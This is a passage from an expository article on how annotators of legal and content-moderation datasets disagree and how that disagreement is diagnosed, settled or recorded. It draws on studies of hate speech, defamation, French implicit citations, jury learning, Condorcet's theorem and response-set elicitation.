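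In one experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second group used a detailed guideline to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15. The short definition did not improve agreement, and annotators who were given it seem to have fallen back on their own views.

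The two distinctions are independent of each other, as these questions about the dog show:

| | Annotator's own belief | One imposed belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | Do you think this dog is large? | Is this dog over 60 cm at the shoulder? |
| **Judgement** | Do you think this dog belongs in a flat? | Does this dog break the building's rule? |

Balagopalan and colleagues put both of Röttger's paradigms in the top row, because in both, annotators assess what a post contains. That is debatable, because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is very close to asking whether it breaks a policy against hate speech.

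The high agreement in Röttger's second group suggests that more precise rules might narrow the gap between labelling features and labelling violations. The rule about dogs left "large" undefined, so workers in both conditions had to choose their own threshold. A limit of 60 cm would have given them less room to be lenient. Neither experiment tested this, and a height limit would help only if it matched what the building's owners meant.

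### Hate speech law as a list of questions

A European Union decision of 2008 obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups, or members of groups, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) turned this offence into yes/no questions about whether a post targets a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence against that group. A post is punishable only if both conditions hold. One post in their dataset incites violence by telling readers to shoot left-wingers, but it is not punishable under this rule because political groups are not on the list.

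The questions were first tested on 156 German posts that volunteers had made up, because prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into real ones. Prosecutors judged each post as a whole, relying on their training, and agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who received only the text of section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which implements the EU rule, agreed very little. Laypeople who answered the list of questions agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors.

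Breaking the rule into questions brought the German study's labels closer to expert judgement, but this may not contradict Balagopalan and colleagues. The German laypeople didn't know how courts read section 130, and the questions gave them that knowledge, whereas labellers needed no such help to apply the dog ban. The German comparison also measured only agreement, so it does not show whether the laypeople were stricter than the prosecutors.

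Two paid laypeople answered the questions for all 1,000 posts, and a lawyer answered them for 101. Kappa between pairs of these annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 on whether there was a protected group and whether there was inciting conduct, but only from 0.33 to 0.43 on the resulting label "punishable". Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation. Their results only partly support this, because "punishable" follows automatically from the other answers and nobody interpreted anything at that step. Disagreement over either condition can produce disagreement over the label, and kappa was probably lower because only about 4% of posts were punishable.

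The question of whether a post incited hatred gives better evidence of disagreement over interpretation. Kappa was 0.11 between the two laypeople, and 0.39 and 0.00 between each of them and the lawyer. These figures are unstable because very few posts met the condition. Low agreement is not surprising, though, because the guideline took its definition from German courts, which require that a statement be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude and that its author intended this effect. Annotators therefore have to judge a stranger's intention to answer what looks like a factual question.

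Software can use such a list too. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) had language models answer a separate question for each element of section 130, then combined the answers with fixed logic. With the three best models, 80% to 86% of flagged posts were punishable according to the dataset. When the same models judged whole posts, the figure was 34% to 49%, even when the prompt explained every element and how they fit together. The comparison favours the list of questions, because the dataset's own labels came from combining answers about elements. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company Rulemapping Group. On the posts that the lawyer labelled, the figure for the same three models using separate questions was lower, at 53% to 62%, though only nine of those posts were punishable.

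So breaking up a rule produced more violation labels in one study and fewer in the other. One reason may be that the dog ban joins its parts with "or", so one mistaken yes can produce a violation, while Section 130 joins its main elements with "and", so one mistaken no can produce an acquittal. If a model correctly recognises each of three required elements 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find about 73% (0.9³) of the true violations. The ICRC also joins its three conditions with "and", so an annotator who wrongly judges one of them unmet will label a direct participant "protected".

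### Where lawyers still judged the whole

Annotators can answer some of the questions that decide whether a post is defamatory, but not all of them. *From legal to technical concept* (Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch) derives a labelling scheme for German defamation offences that later supplied the labels for a 2026 competition. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes the scheme's six steps. In the first three, annotators decide whether a post targets someone with a right to honour, whether it disparages them, and whether it makes a factual claim or expresses an opinion. If it makes a factual claim, the procedure stops there, because a court would have to take evidence on whether the claim was true. If it expresses an opinion, annotators go on to decide whether it is an abusive insult, whether it contributes to a topic of public interest, and whether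 it mainly serves to offend.

When the last three answers conflict, a judge has to weigh free expression against the victim's honour in the circumstances of the case, a step the scheme deliberately leaves out. The competition allowed only "true" and "false", so Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided steps as "not punishable", on the principle that doubt favours the accused. They point out that the opposite default would suit a tool that selects posts for human review. Under their default, "not punishable" can mean that the post is lawful, that nobody checked whether its claim was true, or that nobody weighed the two interests.

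Their tests of language models give only mixed support for asking separate questions. Three of the four open models did best, on average, when they answered each step separately, but the strongest did best with all six steps in a single prompt. The best version of each model missed between 26% and 57% of the punishable posts.

Section 130 poses a similar difficulty because it also requires that a statement be suited to disturbing the public peace. Von Cossel discusses a post that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and wants them wiped out. The post calls for violence against a protected group, but he concludes that it is not punishable under this provision because the majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. An annotator cannot assess that threat from the post alone and needs a view of German society.

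Other projects have left the whole decision to lawyers. For *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance*, Kums, Meyer and colleagues (2025) asked six prosecutors who handle reported comments daily to sort 351 of them into groups of offences. Their labels differed considerably from earlier ones by people without legal training. Some comments that look alike received different labels. For example, a bare demand that foreigners leave the country counted as lawful, but a call to shoot Muslims did not. The researchers thought no definitive judgement of a Nazi-era slogan against communists was possible without looking into the commenter's profile and history.

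People with legal training can still disagree. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law to judge 100 English posts under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom, which took each of them about ten hours. Average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. The German prosecutors may have agreed more because they worked in one office and applied one country's law every day.

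One of the posts read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the experts did not think the wording necessarily showed a racial motive. The third considered when the author had posted it and the dispute over the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the post prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't treat either reading as a mistake, because the instructions had not specified whether to consider political background.

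## Why annotators disagree and how disagreement is settled

Clearer instructions might have settled the experts' dispute over "Deport them all!", but other disagreements need a different remedy, and some have none. A dataset builder can't tell from conflicting labels alone why annotators disagreed, and so should look for the cause before choosing how to settle the case.

### Five causes and how to diagnose them

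Here two annotators disagree about the man beside the pickup truck, for a different reason in each row:

| Cause | Example | What would remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | one of them clicked "armed" by mistake | more care |
| Missing evidence | the object in his hand is too blurred to identify | more evidence, such as the next frame of the video |
| Vague term | "armed" includes having a rifle "close by", and his is four metres away | a stipulated cut-off, such as three metres |
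| Rival interpretations | he cooks for an armed group, and they disagree about whether the law counts cooks as members | an authoritative ruling |
| Rival values | both see a 30% chance that he is a fighter, but only one thinks that is enough to label him a threat | nothing |

A cut-off or a ruling makes the labels match without necessarily changing anyone's mind. An annotator can apply the three-metre limit and still think it silly. A project manager could also make the labels for "threat" match by imposing a threshold of 25%. But lawyers who argue about the cook are asking what the law requires, and most of them accept that a court with the right powers can answer that. The manager's threshold doesn't answer the annotators' question about the 30%, because they disagree about how many harmless people one may endanger to stop a fighter.

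Carelessness is the easiest cause to test for, because people usually correct a slip once they know where to look. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports such a test on 200 legal provisions. Law students marked exceptions, obligations and other elements. They were then shown where they disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could revise their work. Two of the three students who marked exceptions had found 26 and 23 at first. After revision both had 37, close to the third student's 39, and kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.79. They had probably overlooked the rest, although being shown a disagreement also hinted that someone had marked something there. For the consequences in if-then rules, kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.57, so carelessness was probably not the main cause of disagreement about them.

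A builder can also give annotators the same item again weeks later. If their answers change, the cause may be a slip or a vague category boundary. A vague boundary may explain why pathologists changed their answers when they reread their own slides.

The builder tests for missing evidence by giving both annotators more material and checking whether their labels converge. *HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence from a Hong Kong judgment in which a lawyer accepted that the defendant had caused a witness to lose property. The sentence could be a neutral statement or an admission on the defendant's behalf, depending partly on whether the lawyer had authority to bind his client. The case file might show whether he had that authority, which is not clear from the sentence alone.

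When annotators disagree because a term is vague, they will often rank the cases in the same order but set the cut-off in different places. The builder can test for this by asking them to rank ten photographs by how close the rifle is. If the rankings match but the labels differ, specifying a cut-off will help.

To test whether a disagreement comes from rival interpretations, annotators can label the cases again using each other's interpretation. If a lawyer who counts a group's cooks as members can reproduce her colleague's labels by applying his definition, they agree on the facts and differ over the law. Written reasons also help identify rival interpretations, particularly if the same annotator takes the same side in every case of a certain type.

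Values are harder to isolate, but one test is to change the consequence of the label. Annotators could first be told that a person they label a "threat" will have his bag searched, and later that a drone will attack him. An annotator whose labels change has been weighing the consequences. If two annotators agree on the probability and the law but still choose different labels, they are probably weighing the consequences differently.

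In practice, the tests may not give a clear answer. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) had law students identify eight kinds of argument in decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was about 0.95 for arguments from case law but only 0.20 for arguments from practical consequences. The team had already refined its guidelines on more than 200 pilot decisions, adding examples, better definitions and flowcharts, but agreement on the three worst categories improved only modestly. Clear mistakes were rare and there were usually good reasons for either label, so the team attributes the disagreement to the concepts rather than the guidelines. That rules out carelessness as the main cause, but the concepts could either be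 vague or be ones that lawyers interpret in rival ways.

### Implicit citations in French court decisions

French judges sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. For example, a judge who writes that growing rent arrears do not prove bad faith is applying the Code's presumption of good faith. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, built a dataset of 1,015 pairs, each made up of a short passage from a decision and an article it might implicitly apply. Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, did the labelling. Two labelled every pair and agreed on 66.6%, for a kappa of 0.33, and the third decided the remaining 339.

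One of the first two annotators answered yes to 50% of the pairs and the other to 67%. The third annotator judged the 339 disputed pairs and said no to 314 of them. The third therefore sided with the stricter annotator in 73.5% of the disputes, but this is weak evidence for the stricter reading. The published counts imply that when the stricter annotator had said yes, the third agreed in only 9 of 83 cases. The third never saw the 425 pairs that both colleagues had accepted, so nobody knows how many of those the third would also have accepted.

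In 147 of the disputes, the third annotator decided that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims. One of the few disputes that ended in "yes" also concerned the line between fact and law. The judge wrote that a car business could not refuse to perform its contract because it had not shown that it was permanently without electricity. One annotator read this as a finding of fact. Another thought the judge was applying the rule that only a sufficiently serious breach justifies such a refusal, and the third agreed. Floro and colleagues connect these cases with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is uncertain.

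Another 61 disputes ended with a finding that special rules applied instead of the Civil Code. In one, a judge called the copy of a credit offer only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. One annotator took this as an application of the article, but another objected that consumer credit has its own code with its own rules on proof. Their disagreement was about which code governs the case, so a sharper definition of "implicit" would not settle it.

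The researchers then tested language models on the same pairs. Their best system, a combination of four models, matched the final label on 77% of them. Among pairs whose final label was "no", it wrongly labelled 14.3% of the disputed ones "yes", compared with 8.4% of the agreed ones. Most of the individual classifiers showed the same difference. Disputed pairs were one-third of the dataset but produced two-thirds of the false positives (45 of 66). That comparison exaggerates the effect because nearly all disputes ended in "no", so disputed pairs made up 314 of the 565 on which a false positive was possible.

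The system was also overconfident about disputed pairs. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.30 for disputed pairs and 0.15 for the others. The difference in missed citations was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, because only 25 disputed pairs were settled as "yes".

All 45 wrong answers on disputed pairs match the label that one of the two main annotators gave, so they are errors only if the third annotator was right. Floro and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty comes from real legal ambiguity or from something they did not measure. Two features of the study also limit what it shows about other datasets and models. The researchers kept only pairs to which OpenAI's o3, a strong model, answered yes, so every pair labelled "no" is one that o3 answered wrongly. The models they tested were open ones with at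 most 70 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

### What legal datasets keep

Floro and colleagues could find this pattern because they had kept the first two labels. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how the builders of legal datasets for machine learning handle conflicting annotations, and found that they had removed all traces of disagreement from every dataset he analysed. The accompanying publications often explained little about how the builders got from the annotations to the "gold standard" (the ground truth), so readers could hardly judge how reliable it was. According to *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Braun examined 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This average can include only projects that measured and reported agreement.

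Some datasets show no disagreement because only one person annotated them. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work on explaining the predicted outcomes of court cases relied on a single expert's annotations, although lawyers are known to disagree about the facts of a case.

Keeping the individual labels takes almost no extra work. Koref and colleagues published every annotator's labels along with the final ones, so anyone who distrusts their arbiter can settle disagreements by a different rule.

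### Ways of settling a case

The simplest way to settle disagreement is a majority vote. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, had five law students in Quebec judge 297 simplified sentences from insurance contracts. For two of the questions, the researchers used the majority answer as the ground truth and broke ties at random. They also asked the students to score how well each sentence preserved the legal meaning, from 1 to 10, and stored the average. Alpha on that question was 0.10, partly because two of the students gave the lowest score much more often than the other three. With disagreement like this, the average can describe an opinion that none of the students holds. If three students score a sentence 9 and two score it 1, the average is 5.8, which falls in the study's range for "seems imprecise".

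A senior arbiter avoids such compromises by choosing one answer. In the Czech project, the arbiter could choose only between labels that the original annotators had proposed, so at least two people had approved every final label. The arbiter's habits can still shape the dataset, as happened with the senior pathologist who decided the split melanoma cases. Arbiters also tend to see only disputed cases, so they tend to miss mistakes that both annotators made.

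High agreement can result from an earlier decision about who is right. In Hong Kong, Xuan and colleagues trained their ten annotators until they matched at least 80% of the labels the researchers had prepared. The annotators later reached a kappa of 0.8 on the 10% of sentences that more than one of them labelled. This shows that they had learned the scheme well, but it is weaker evidence that other lawyers would label the sentences the same way.

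Discussion works best for slips and overlooked evidence, because one annotator can show the other what she missed. Koref and colleagues used a version called "forced agreement" when students disagreed about whether a whole decision was formalistic, meaning it kept to the wording of the rules and avoided arguments from purpose or justice. The students had to discuss the case and propose a solution with reasons, but the arbiter could still overrule them. A junior annotator may give way to a confident one, so that the file records an agreement that doesn't exist. The EU legislation study hid the other annotators' labels during the revision to guard against this.

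A project can also treat its own decisions as precedents. If the team decides that a cook who never fights is not a member of the armed group, it records the decision and its reasons, then labels similar cooks the same way. This makes the labels consistent and saves time, but an early mistake spreads to every similar case. Somebody has to decide which cases are similar, and a cook who also carries ammunition may need a new decision. If the team changes its mind about cooks, it has to relabel the earlier cases.

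Sometimes a legal norm already answers the question, and the builder can use it in place of the annotators' labels. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, asked eight people which personal details are necessary on which web forms. The researchers stored "yes" only if no rater disagreed, and the result was 50 "yes", 460 "no" and 232 "unsure". They then looked for American rules on student records, medical privacy and tax that applied to particular forms, and let those rules override the raters. "Unsure" fell to 185, while "yes" rose to 87 and "no" to 470. (Both sets of counts add up to 742, although the study describes only 714 combinations, so the exact numbers are doubtful.)

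Looking up the law works well when the norm is specific, such as the American requirement to give a tax number when paying more than $10,000 in cash. Raters who had never heard of the requirement were not really disagreeing about it. With a norm like direct participation in hostilities, though, the dataset builder would first have to choose an interpretation, so whoever looked up the law would be deciding the question that divided the annotators.

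### Two kinds of adjudicator for the same medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared two forms of adjudication on the same material. They collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and the language model GPT-5 marked the sections that contained factual errors. Cecil and Freedman then selected 834 sections for adjudication, nearly all because the human annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Medical experts judged these sections using their training, and fact-checkers did so by looking for published evidence. Both groups also read the earlier comments, including GPT-5's.

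The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed in about 73% of cases. Both groups found errors in most sections, so they would often have agreed by chance, and a measure similar to kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.18. Only the medical expert found an error in about 18% of cases, and only the fact-checker did in 9%.

Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same kind. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of theirs, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Agreement between the two methods falls between those figures. Although the figures come from different sections, they suggest that the choice of person may matter about as much as the choice between clinical experience and published evidence.

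Several of the five causes probably contributed to the disagreement. The experts indicated in 12% of their judgements that they needed to do more research, which suggests that evidence was missing. The definition of an error also changed during the project. The original annotators did not have to verify references, but the medical experts' instructions counted a non-existent publication as a possible minor inaccuracy. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't distinguish simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, from true disagreement.

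The choice of labels changed GPT-5's score as an error detector enormously. Precision is the share of flagged sections that contain an error according to the labels, recall is the share of those errors that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two:

| Labels used as ground truth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators' unanimous labels, with medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% | 80 |
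| Original annotators' unanimous labels, with fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% | 85 |
| Original annotators' unanimous labels only | 2% | 83% | 4 |

The original annotators had unanimously found an error in only six sections, so in the last row almost everything GPT-5 flagged counted as a false alarm. The two higher scores probably overstate its performance, because its flags helped select the sections and the adjudicators had read its comments. Even so, an engineer with only the unanimous labels would have rejected a useful detector.

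### Soft labels, perspectivism and juries

A project doesn't have to settle every case. If 12 of 20 annotators think a dog breaks the building's rule, the file can store a soft label of 0.6 for "violation" and 0.4 for "no violation". The loss is the sum of −log *p* for both classes, weighted by these shares, where *p* is the probability the model gives the class. A model that gives "violation" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.67, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.98. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the annotators' split. With a single stored label of "violation", the model at 0.9 would have had the lower loss.

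A model could learn from soft labels which cases experts dispute, which it can't learn from single labels, but it wouldn't learn why they dispute them. A 60–40 split could come from a blurred photograph, a vague word or a disagreement between two schools of law. A form that let annotators select several answers would at least show whether each annotator was torn. As with the two allied armies' labels for cooks, the 0.6 is the share of labels, not the probability that something is true.

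Perspectivist modelling keeps each annotator's labels separate and treats the differences between them as information. A perspectivist model might predict each annotator's answers, and engineers can test any model against each person's labels separately. Floro and colleagues sympathise with this approach but keep a single final label, arguing that cases have to be decided. In their tests on French pairs, the choice of labels changed which of two models was more accurate. Google's Gemma-2-27B labelled 94% of the pairs "yes", and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B labelled 22% "yes". LLaMA was more accurate when judged by the final labels (65% to 49%), but Gemma was more accurate when judged by the labels of the annotator who said yes more often (69% to 47%). Neither did well, since a program that always answered yes would have matched that annotator on 67% of the pairs.

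Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of annotators explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label a new item. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six belong to the group that a comment insults, and the system combines that jury's predicted votes. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the insulted group and 30% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. A jury of twelve with no members of that group would cast 3.6 votes for "toxic" on average, and a jury with six would cast 6.6. In the researchers' field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifications.

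This suits a category such as "toxic", where much of what one wants to know is how the affected people react. It suits a legal category less well. An engineer who fills a jury with lawyers trained by the US Department of Defense will get "targetable" for the cook, and one who fills it with ICRC lawyers will get "protected". The jury's composition would then decide the legal question, and it is doubtful that an engineer should choose it.

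### The Condorcet jury theorem

People who store the majority label often assume that a group is more likely to be right than one person. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and that the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

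With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each annotator is right 70% of the time, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. If each is right only 40% of the time, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, and voting makes the labels worse. Larger groups magnify both effects:

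| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

Annotators can easily be right less than half the time on the cases that matter most. In Cecil and Freedman's study, an individual annotator found only about 21% of the errors in the labels that included the medical experts' decisions. If three such annotators voted independently, their majority would find only about 11%. An annotator could still have high overall accuracy, because most sections contained no error and annotators rarely raised false alarms.

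Annotators' errors are often not independent either, because annotators share a guideline, a training course and the same blurred photograph. Suppose that each annotator is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the images and 10% of the time on the rest, which show shovels that look like rifles. Each annotator is then right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time. Instead, the majority is right on 97.2% of the easy images and 2.8% of the shovels, or 73.6% in total. Adding annotators can never raise this above 75%, because a larger group is even more likely to call the shovels rifles, so a photograph from another angle would help more than a hundred extra votes.

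Discussion before the vote also makes the annotators' judgements less independent. It may still be worthwhile if sharing evidence makes each annotator more accurate. But their agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because three people who have all accepted one colleague's argument are roughly as reliable as that argument.

### Voting without an independent right answer

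The theorem depends on *p*, the probability that an annotator is right. If the question is whether a man is holding a rifle, someone could in principle estimate *p* by checking a sample of such men in person. In the cook's case, two annotators know all the facts but interpret the law differently, and no authority has settled which reading is correct. If no correct reading exists apart from what people decide, *p* is undefined and the theorem can't be applied. Defining the right answer as the one most annotators give would make the majority right by definition, so the vote would not be evidence of anything.

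Some legal philosophers believe that even hard cases have a right answer, which no court has yet found. If so, the theorem can apply to the cook's case, but it justifies following the majority only if annotators are right more than half the time. Nobody can check this without already knowing the answers. If a whole profession has learned the wrong theory, adding more annotators from it makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

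The theorem becomes useful again if annotators are asked instead how the country's highest court would decide the case. That question has an answer independent of the annotators, at least once the court rules, and lawyers may well predict it better than chance. A label based on such a vote is a forecast and should be marked as one in the dataset.

A vote can also measure opinion, which doesn't require the question to have a right answer. If 14 of 20 prosecutors in an office would treat a comment as punishable, that result describes the office and helps predict what will happen to the comment there. The sample has to represent the people it is meant to describe, and five students hired for the summer may not.

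A majority vote can make a decision for a group that has to act. Many courts decide by majority when their judges disagree, and the losing judges needn't think the majority was more likely to be correct. They accept the result because the law gives the court the power to decide and each judge an equal say. That power doesn't by itself settle whether the court's decision makes a label true.

Annotators rarely have the authority to settle a legal question. If a project needs one label for training, it can still let five law students vote on the cook, toss a coin or follow the project leader. If the students split 3–2, the project should store the split and their readings of the law with the label, so that an army's lawyers can replace the result without relabelling the whole dataset.

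## Uncertain, contested and abstain classes

Recording disagreement between annotators works only if each of them has chosen a label. Many annotation forms let people decline to choose, usually by ticking a single "unsure" box, so very different problems can be recorded in the same way.

Suppose an army's drone films a man carrying two crates to a farmhouse where an armed group's fighters are based. Four annotators have to decide whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and all four tick "unsure". Anna can't see what is in the crates, so she has insufficient evidence. Ben knows what is in them, but he is labelling a later moment, when the man has made his delivery and stopped for tea halfway home. The ICRC counts the return journey as participation until the person has physically separated from the operation and resumed other activities, and it is unclear whether stopping for tea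 meets that test, so Ben's case is borderline. Carla knows that the crates hold ammunition for the group's general stock and that lawyers disagree about whether delivering it counts, so her case is contested. Dan can see the markings on the crates clearly but has never learned to read them, so he can't answer a question that a weapons specialist could answer at once.

The file shows four identical ticks. Buying a better camera will help Anna but none of the others. A model trained on "unsure" as a class of its own has to learn a category that mixes closed crates, tea breaks and legal disputes. If engineers delete the cases instead, they test the model only on videos the annotators found easy, and it will probably do worse in use than in the test.

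*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two of these problems in tests of language models. A task is ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Dan's problem is a lack of training, which is neither ambiguity nor vagueness.

### A record with separate fields

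A project can replace the box with a record that keeps the facts, the annotator's confidence in them, the interpretation applied and the resulting labels apart. Here is one for the man with the crates, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 06:40, on the way to the farmhouse |
| Facts seen | a man in civilian clothes carries two closed crates to fighters |
| Facts inferred: the crates | ammunition for an attack this morning 35%, ammunition for general stock 25%, food 40% |
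| Facts inferred: the man | regularly works for the group 30%, has a lasting combat role 0% |
| Interpretation applied | ICRC guidance of 2009 |
| Result under that interpretation | targetable 35%, protected 65% |
| Result under the American reading | targetable 72%, protected 28% |
| Outside the annotator's competence | crate markings, referred to a weapons specialist |

The two results come from combining the same facts with different rules:

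| What the crates hold | ICRC reading | American reading |
|---|---|---|
| ammunition for this morning's attack | targetable | targetable |
| ammunition for general stock | protected | targetable* |
| food | protected | targetable only if he regularly works for the group* |

*An asterisk marks an inference from the general criteria.*

On the ICRC's reading, the man is targetable only in the first row (35% probability), where the ammunition is for a specific attack. On the American reading, he is also targetable in the second row, and in 30% of the cases in the third, because regular support work can make him a member of the group. The probability that he is targetable is then 35% + 25% + (0.3 × 40%) = 72%, assuming that what he is carrying is independent of whether he works for the group.

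If a reliable informant then reports that the crates hold ammunition for general stock, the figures become 0% on the ICRC's reading and 100% on the American one. Evidence could still move both figures before the report, but now the case is purely contested, and no further evidence can bring them together. An "unsure" tick would not distinguish the case before the report from the case after it.

For the tea break, the annotator should write "borderline" rather than "50% still returning", and name the term that has no clear limit, so that the project can decide how to treat stops on the way home. A percentage would suggest that a better view might reveal a missing fact, when everyone already knows where the man is and what he is doing.

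A record like this takes much longer to fill in than a tick. Few people can reliably tell a 35% chance from a 45% chance, so most projects would do better with a few levels, such as "unlikely" and "likely", each with a stated range. Annotators may also describe facts differently once they know what follows from them, as the experiment with the dog ban suggests. One person could fill in the facts and a lawyer could add the labels, although the project would have to pay both. The expense is easiest to justify for test sets and disputed cases. In return, if a court later settles the law on ammunition carriers, the project can recalculate the labels without anyone rewatching the video.

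### Forced choice and response sets

An easier change is to let annotators tick every label they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what is lost when a form doesn't allow this. The paper covers language models used as judges, for example to rate how toxic or fluent another model's output is. Developers usually check such a judge by reducing people's ratings to one "gold label" per item and comparing the judge's ratings with those labels.

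Forced choice requires a rater to pick exactly one option. Response-set elicitation asks her to select every option that could reasonably apply, so she can answer a yes/no question with "yes", "no" or both. A rater who would have selected both has to break the tie when forced to choose, and the file doesn't show that there was a tie or how she broke it.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

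*O* = *F* × (*E* × *θ*)

Here *θ* lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. *E* tabulates the probabilities that a slip turns one response set into another, and *F* tabulates the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each single option. *O* is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which is all most projects collect.

Take two comments, each rated by 100 people who make no slips:

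| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choices: toxic / not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Comment 2 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 / 60 |

Of the 40 people who accept both answers for the first comment, 10 choose "toxic" when forced to pick one and 30 choose "not toxic". The forced choices are then the same for both comments, but 70 people find "toxic" a reasonable description of the first and only 40 find it reasonable for the second. A website that hides comments when at least half of its raters accept the label "toxic" should hide the first and keep the second, but it can't tell them apart from forced choices alone.

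The same problem can make a language model seem a worse judge than it is. If the model, like the human raters, rates both labels as reasonable for the first comment but breaks ties towards "toxic", it will seem to disagree with them. Another model may match the forced choices because it breaks ties as people do, yet be worse at identifying which labels are reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that selecting a judge by validating it against forced choices could result in one that performed as much as 31% worse than the judge selected using response sets. They measured performance by how well a judge matched people's decisions about which outputs to block, or how well it estimated the prevalence of a property such as toxicity.

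The existing datasets held only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human response sets. They assumed a probability that someone who had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in language models. For the fluency of summaries, that range was 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show how much damage forced choice could do if people's values are similar to the models', but not how often people are torn between the options. The researchers also assume that all raters break ties in the same way, which they acknowledge may be false.

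For projects that can collect only a few new ratings, they recommend collecting both kinds for a small sample. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings were enough to estimate *F* and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If the question has only two options, they prefer to add a clearly defined "maybe" instead.

Response sets can also help to tell borderline cases from contested ones. If each of 20 lawyers accepts both "targetable" and "protected" for a man drinking tea, the term or the evidence is probably unclear. If 10 accept only the first label and 10 only the second, they have probably adopted rival readings. But annotators may select both labels because they can't see inside closed crates, so the form still has to ask for a reason.

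### Withholding the label until context arrives

Some test sets mark cases that can't yet be labelled. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one, *RuleSafe-VL*, from 2,166 image-text pairs, with rules adapted from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They call a case decidable if the rules it triggers lead to only one outcome, and underdetermined if missing context could change the outcome. For example, a platform may ban pictures of severe injuries but allow them for medical teaching. If a post shows a deep wound and nothing reveals why someone posted it, the case is underdetermined.

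The set contains 1,248 underdetermined cases (58%). This share reflects the researchers' choices, not how common such posts are. These cases start without a final label. The researchers then add an audience (general or child-oriented) and a purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none), and experts label the outcome for each combination the researchers use. Each label applies to the post in that context, so the same picture can be compliant in one row of the file and non-compliant in another.

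Models were poor at detecting when information was missing. The best of ten models had an average F1 score of 64.5 across the two classes, while two human experts averaged 88.9 on a sample. Giving the models the rules as a structured list raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. When the context was supplied, the best model gave the right outcome for every version of a case only 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the experts.

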